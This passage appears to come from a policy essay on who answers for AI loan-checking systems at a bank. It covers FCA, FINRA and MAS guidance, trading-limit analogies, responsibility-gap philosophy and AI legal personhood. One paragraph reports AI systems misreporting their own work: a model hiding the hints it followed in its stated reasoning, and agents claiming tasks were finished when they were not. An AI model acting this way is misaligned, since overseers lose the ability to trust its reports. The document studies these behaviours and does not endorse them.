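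Deciding what counts as a reasonable step is difficult. A head of lending can ask a loan officer why he refused a plumber a loan and judge whether the answer makes sense. If one AI made the decision and another approved it, she can't supervise it that way. She can act only indirectly, by testing the systems, limiting them, and hiring enough reviewers. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the Mills Review recommends that the FCA clarify how the regime applies once decisions are "distributed across systems".

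The FCA published its expectations for AI agents in November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest, rather than only give information. Firms have to identify which of these activities need authorisation. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) adds that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. This makes senior managers responsible but doesn't specify what miss rate they may accept or how often they should test for it.

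FINRA comes closer to addressing AI checkers. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says that FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, including the rule that every firm needs a reasonably designed system of supervision. If a firm relies on generative AI as part of that system, its procedures "may consider the integrity, reliability and accuracy of the AI model". So FINRA accepts that AI can help with supervision, but the word "may" leaves firms a lot of freedom over how to check it. The report also suggests recording which model version was in use and when.

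Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, warns that AI agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, he lists the kinds of agents that brokerage firms are beginning to explore, including agents that monitor trading for signs of manipulation and agents that trade.

FINRA's next annual report, published in December 2026, is more cautious about giving agents power to act. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists suggested safeguards that include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. Brokers already have automatic limits on every order, so FINRA evidently doesn't think those limits make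 it safe to let an agent trade. A bank that followed the same advice would let its working AI recommend a loan but not pay it out.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They cover AI agents and make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing the risks. MAS already expected firms to identify the senior managers responsible for each core function. All three regulators have therefore placed AI agents under the existing duties of firms and their managers.

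### How far the comparison holds for the bank

A trading limit is much easier to verify than an AI checker. If a customer's limit is $10 million, a tester can send one order that would take the customer just below it and another that would take them just above it, and know what should happen to each. Loan decisions have no such line between right and wrong. A checker that handles one self-employed applicant correctly may misjudge the next, so tests can only estimate how often it fails.

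Changes to an AI checker are also harder to assess. If a broker raises a limit from $10 million to $12 million, anyone can see which orders will now get through. If the checker's maker replaces the underlying model, the new version might understand seasonal income better but miss more forged payslips, and nobody can tell this from reading the change.

The contrast isn't absolute, though. Choosing a sensible limit takes judgement. Knight's individual controls were simple, but the system as a whole wasn't, and it failed because old and new code interacted in a way nobody had tested.

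Fixed limits also serve a different purpose from a checker. They cap the damage from a flood of bad orders but let through any bad order that is small enough. The bank could set a similar limit on refusals. It refuses about 300 of every 1,000 applicants, so it might halt all letters whenever more than 350 of the last 1,000 decisions were refusals. If a broken data feed made the working AI refuse everyone, this limit would halt the letters after about 70 more applications. But no limit of this kind would reveal the 20 errors that the checker misses each day, because they amount to only two in every 1,000 decisions and the number of refusals varies by far more than that through chance.

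Speed is a weaker excuse for the bank than for a broker. No person could have checked Knight's orders fast enough, but the bank uses a machine only because it is cheaper than hiring readers. The bank can also hold a letter overnight, which a broker can't do with most orders.

Brokers and banks also have different incentives. Knight lost $460 million from its mistake, and everyone there knew about it by mid-morning. Brokers would therefore want order limits even if no law required them. When the bank wrongly refuses a plumber, he suffers most of the harm, and the bank may never find out. A bank therefore has less reason to look for its checker's mistakes and needs more pressure from its regulator than a broker does.

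Several of the trading rules would still work well at the bank:

- The bank, and not the checker's maker, should decide when a new version of the model goes live, as "direct and exclusive control" would require.
- A named person should authorise each new version after testing it on the bank's own files, and should start it on a small share of applications.
- Software should match every letter that leaves the bank with a decision that the checker passed or a reviewer approved, and hold any letter that has no match.
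- Written instructions should state who can halt lending, and at what point they must do so.

An annual certificate could also work for AI checkers if it were specific. A chief executive can't honestly certify that an AI checker is correct, but she could certify which version the bank is using, its miss rate in the latest tests, who accepted that rate, and when someone last tested the button that stops the letters. Knight's chief executive could sign a vague sentence about processes without noticing what it left out, but it would be harder to overlook a blank where the miss rate should be.

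## Must the accountable party be a human being?

A chief executive can sign a certificate for an AI checker, but letting the checker sign it would seem absurd. IBM gave the reason in a 1979 slide, recalled in the Blog of the APA (2023), which said that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. Banks have ignored that conclusion, but most people still accept that a computer can't be held accountable.

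Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. An accountable party must be able to give its real reasons for what it did.
2. It must be open to consequences that matter to it.
3. Current AI systems fail one or both of these conditions.
4. So a person or a company must answer for what an AI checker does.

### Giving real reasons

*AI and Responsibility* (Kiener, 2024) defines answering for an action as explaining what seemed to justify it. Listing its causes isn't enough. An eyewitness can report that the checker passed the plumber's refusal at 14:02, but she can't explain what seemed to justify passing it.

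People often get their own reasons wrong. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality. Similarly, a loan officer who rejects an applicant because of her accent may sincerely believe the reason was her irregular income. If accountability required complete knowledge of one's own reasons, few people could be held accountable.

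AI systems also give unreliable explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Baum and colleagues cite a study of working AI agents in which some agents reported tasks as finished when the state of the computer system showed they were not.

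In one way, though, a checker's reasons are easier to test than a person's. Suppose a checker approves a loan refusal and its explanation is that the applicant's debts were 45% of his income. The bank can change the figure to 25% and rerun the file with nothing else changed. If the checker still approves the refusal, the explanation was at best incomplete. Nobody can test a loan officer this way, because she remembers the file. Future checkers might pass such tests consistently, so requiring the accountable party to give its real reasons excludes today's systems more clearly than it excludes AI in general.

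### Consequences that matter

There is no good evidence that an AI loan checker has anything of its own to lose. If the regulator fined the checker €1 million, the bank or the checker's maker would pay, because the checker has no money. The regulator could instead order the maker to retrain or delete the checker, but the maker would do the work and bear the cost.

Incentives are the usual way to control people who act on someone else's behalf. An employer assumes that a salesman has interests of his own and pays him a commission to align them with the firm's. Baum and colleagues argue that this assumption doesn't carry over to AI agents. When an agent goes wrong, its dispositions differ from what its user wanted, and a bonus or a fine doesn't change those dispositions.

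Retraining is an incomplete substitute for punishment. It can change a model's behaviour more directly than a fine changes a person's, but prevention is only one purpose of blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) also mentions expressing the feelings of people who were wronged, reinforcing shared norms and compensating victims. Deleting a model would do little to achieve any of these for the plumber.

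Philosophers still disagree about whether only humans can be morally responsible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If an AI system had interests, sanctions might work on it, but a regulator would first have to find out what those interests were, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

### Why companies can be accountable

Companies aren't human and have no feelings, yet regulators and courts routinely hold them to account. In *Pompeii Estates v Consolidated Edison*, a 1977 New York case, a power company that had negligently cut off a customer's electricity blamed its computer for the decision and lost. The law professor James Grimmelmann, quoted by Blackman (2012) in *"The Computer Did It" Defense*, thinks this excuse is no better than blaming "Bob the lineman". If a company can be accountable without a mind, perhaps an AI checker can be too.

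Unlike an AI system, a company has money to lose and people inside it who care about losing it. When Knight Capital lost $460 million, its shareholders and staff had strong reason to find out why. A company also has people who can explain its decisions and change them. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director of a corporation must be a natural person. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, finds the same limit across American jurisdictions.

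So the accountable party doesn't have to be a human being, but it must have people behind it who can give reasons and feel the consequences. The second step of the argument is too strict, because consequences can reach a party through the people who control it. This still doesn't make the checker an accountable party, because the people who control it work for the bank and the maker, and a regulator who reaches them is already holding those companies to account.

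### Does somebody always have to answer?

The last step of the argument doesn't follow from the others. If the checker can't be accountable, it is still possible that nobody is.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers make it easy for the people who should be accountable to avoid it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits the four barriers to accountability she described. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who is responsible when it fails. Another is that people excuse errors as unavoidable "bugs". A third is that they blame the computer, which makes as much sense as blaming the bullet in a shooting. The fourth is that software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them.

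The excuse about bugs has become more plausible since 1996, because models that learn from data always make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. As long as it performs that well, they can describe every missed cancer as expected. At the bank, a published miss rate of 10% could be used in the same way. The regulator learns from it how often the checker fails, but it can also make each failure look like nobody's fault. To prevent this, the regulator has to ask who decided that 10% was acceptable.

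Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes there is nobody to blame, whereas Nissenbaum believed that there usually was somebody. Traditionally, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer for one that doesn't. Both rules depend on somebody being able to predict and control the machine, which isn't the case when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since the sale.

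Matthias thought human supervision doesn't solve the problem if the machine is too fast for people or knows more than they do. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the software. He thought society couldn't realistically give up such machines, and that blaming people for what they couldn't control would be unjust, so society would have to find a new way to deal with the gap.

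Matthias's argument doesn't fit the bank well. The bank can't predict which 20 errors its checker will miss tomorrow, but it can predict that there will be about 20. Matthias dismissed this kind of reply in a footnote, because a statistic about lifts in general can't guarantee that a particular lift won't make an error. But a bank that sends out 10,000 decisions a day chose to accept a predictable number of errors. It could have had people read the files instead, so that choice was under its control.

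Matthias has more recently discussed power as well as prediction. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of at least four gaps. They also point out that large companies and bureaucracies produced such gaps before AI did. The bank could have any of the four:

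| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and a rare interaction between the two AI systems still produced a wrong refusal |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to one another | A reviewer confirms a refusal but can't tell the plumber why |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to a public forum | A state-owned bank relies on lending criteria that its software supplier keeps secret |
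| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The checker's designers care only about reducing false alarms |

The division matters because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A compensation fund would pay the plumber but wouldn't give him an explanation. Software that produced better explanations would help the reviewer, but it wouldn't make the designers care about wrongful refusals. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "solutionism" for the belief that a new technical tool or legal rule is enough by itself. They would instead design the whole arrangement, including the staff's jobs and training, to respond to the reasons of the people it should serve.

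### Critics of the gap

Some philosophers accept that there are gaps but don't find them alarming. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper precautions. Society accepts this if engineers have made failures as rare as is feasible and kept the risk to each person low. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people still disagree about what it means for AI. The bank has this problem, since no regulator has told it what miss rate is low enough.

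Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and making them is a heavy burden. If a machine decided which of two patients got the last hospital bed, no doctor would have to live with having chosen. This argument gives a bank little excuse, because refusing a loan is rarely a tragic choice, and the bank would benefit from the gap while the plumber would bear the harm.

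In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, arguing that responsibility is a flexible practice that people can adapt to new kinds of actor. Kiener also denies that there is a gap, because he thinks too many people are responsible.

Kiener starts from a case that the philosopher Bernard Williams made famous. A lorry driver hits and kills a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if he shrugged and called it bad luck. The parents can demand that he tell them what happened and assure them that he took care. Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, whether or not she was at fault. "I did my best, but I failed" may be enough of an answer if the facts are clear.

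On this view, the bank and the makers of both AI systems may all owe the plumber an answer. That removes the gap but creates a practical problem, because each of them can wait for the others to answer first. The law can avoid this by requiring the bank to go first. Kiener's standard is also too low for a regulator. An employee who apologises sincerely but can't change the checker meets that standard, even though the same error can happen again the next day.

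### Making the AI a legal person

Legislators could try to close the gap by making the AI itself a legal person, able to own money and be sued. In a resolution on robotics, the European Parliament (2017) asked the Commission to consider, among other options, eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

The suggestion of electronic personhood attracted more attention than its place in the resolution deserved. It was the last of six options, after compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The resolution also stated that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human and not a robot, and that the longer someone had trained a robot, the greater that trainer's responsibility should be. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 Parliament itself declared that AI systems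 have neither legal personality nor a human conscience.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main objection in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that the law could make an AI a legal person, as it already does with companies. But they warned that owners could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability, and that victims might have no effective way to hold the machine to account. Suppose the bank registered its checker as a person and gave it €100,000. If the checker then missed 2,000 errors that cost people €500 each, the victims would lose €1 million. They would recover a tenth of that, and the bank would owe nothing more.

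The law allows limited companies to create a similar shield, but a company has human directors, and courts can sometimes hold its owners liable. Legislators could also get most of the benefits of an electronic person more simply. They could make the bank insure its checker or pay into a fund, which were other options on Parliament's list, and leave the bank liable for the rest.

Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and natural features such as rivers. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 proposed to bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers as well.

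These laws may not prevent an AI from running a company with no people in it. Fagan discusses a route that the legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed, in which someone founds a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then leaves. The company is the legal person, so nobody has to grant that status to the AI. An American model law dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days, but it seems to let the operating agreement change that rule. Fagan thinks companies without human managers are probably illegal in general, though this type has a better chance of being legal than others, and that courts could often still trace responsibility to the founder. If one of these companies sold the bank its checker, the bank would have nobody to question when the checker failed, which is a good reason not to buy from it.

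### Should the law still require individual overseers?

Even if people must answer for an AI checker, that doesn't mean a person must watch it work. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and found that people can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of a human overseer makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. The low catch rates in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers support the first finding, at least for people approving routine commands.

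Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

For the bank, this would reverse the burden of proof. Before sending any automated refusals, the bank would have to show its regulator how many planted errors the reviewers and the checker caught, and naming three reviewers wouldn't be enough. This seems clearly better than a rule that only requires someone to hold the post. But Green was writing about government agencies, and a private bank has no voters, so a regulator would have to stand in for them. Approval in advance also covers the system as a whole, so a plumber whom an approved system wrongly refuses would still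 need somewhere to appeal.

Fagan expects human oversight to become less necessary as machines improve. Nobody asks an accountant to redo a pocket calculator's sums, and he thinks company directors will eventually be able to rely on AI in the same way. They would then only have to make sure that the machine was still better than people, which might just mean keeping the software up to date. He also cites Orly Lobel among writers who would remove humans from some decisions because they think human involvement does more harm than good.

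The arithmetic partly supports Fagan. At present, someone rereading the files that the bank's checker passed would need about 40 hours to find one error. If the checker's miss rate fell from 10% to 1%, she would need about 400 hours. At some point the bank could prevent more harm by spending her wages on something else.

But the comparison with a calculator is limited. Everyone agrees on what 7 times 8 is, whereas deciding whether to lend against seasonal income partly means choosing which risks to take and who should bear them. An up-to-date version of the checker could also be worse for some applicants, so the directors would need test results and people who can understand them.

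The other arguments for keeping people involved don't depend on who catches more errors. Kiener bases the duty to answer on dignity. Someone who explains herself to a person she has harmed treats him as entitled to make claims on her. This is a reason to give the plumber a human being to talk to after a refusal. It is a much weaker reason to have someone approve the refusal beforehand, since approving it in 1.2 seconds shows him no respect. The cost of these conversations depends mainly on how many people complain, so even a bank with a nearly perfect checker would need staff for them.

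People need more than a conversation to contest a decision that affects them. Baum and colleagues point out that they need recognised standing to object and the resources to do it, as well as readable records. The Blog of the APA gives a different reason for having a human decide on a loan, which is that a computer can't take in information it wasn't built to receive. That was true of older credit-scoring software, but a language model can read a letter about a broken wrist. It lacks the authority to decide that the bank's rule on falling income is unfair and should change. The bank would therefore need a reviewer who could change the rule, or at least send it to the head of lending with a right to a reply.

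Democratic control matters most when the decision-maker is a public body. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how automation moved discretion from the officials who met citizens to the programmers and data analysts who turned the law into software. Many of these specialists work for private suppliers, and voters can't question them. Replacing the last human reviewers in a benefits office with an AI checker would move even more discretion away from officials, even if the checker made fewer mistakes. The argument applies less directly to a private bank, because voters never set its lending policy. But Parliament decides what counts as discrimination, and if it changes the definition, someone at the bank must have the power to make both AI systems follow it and the duty to prove that they do.
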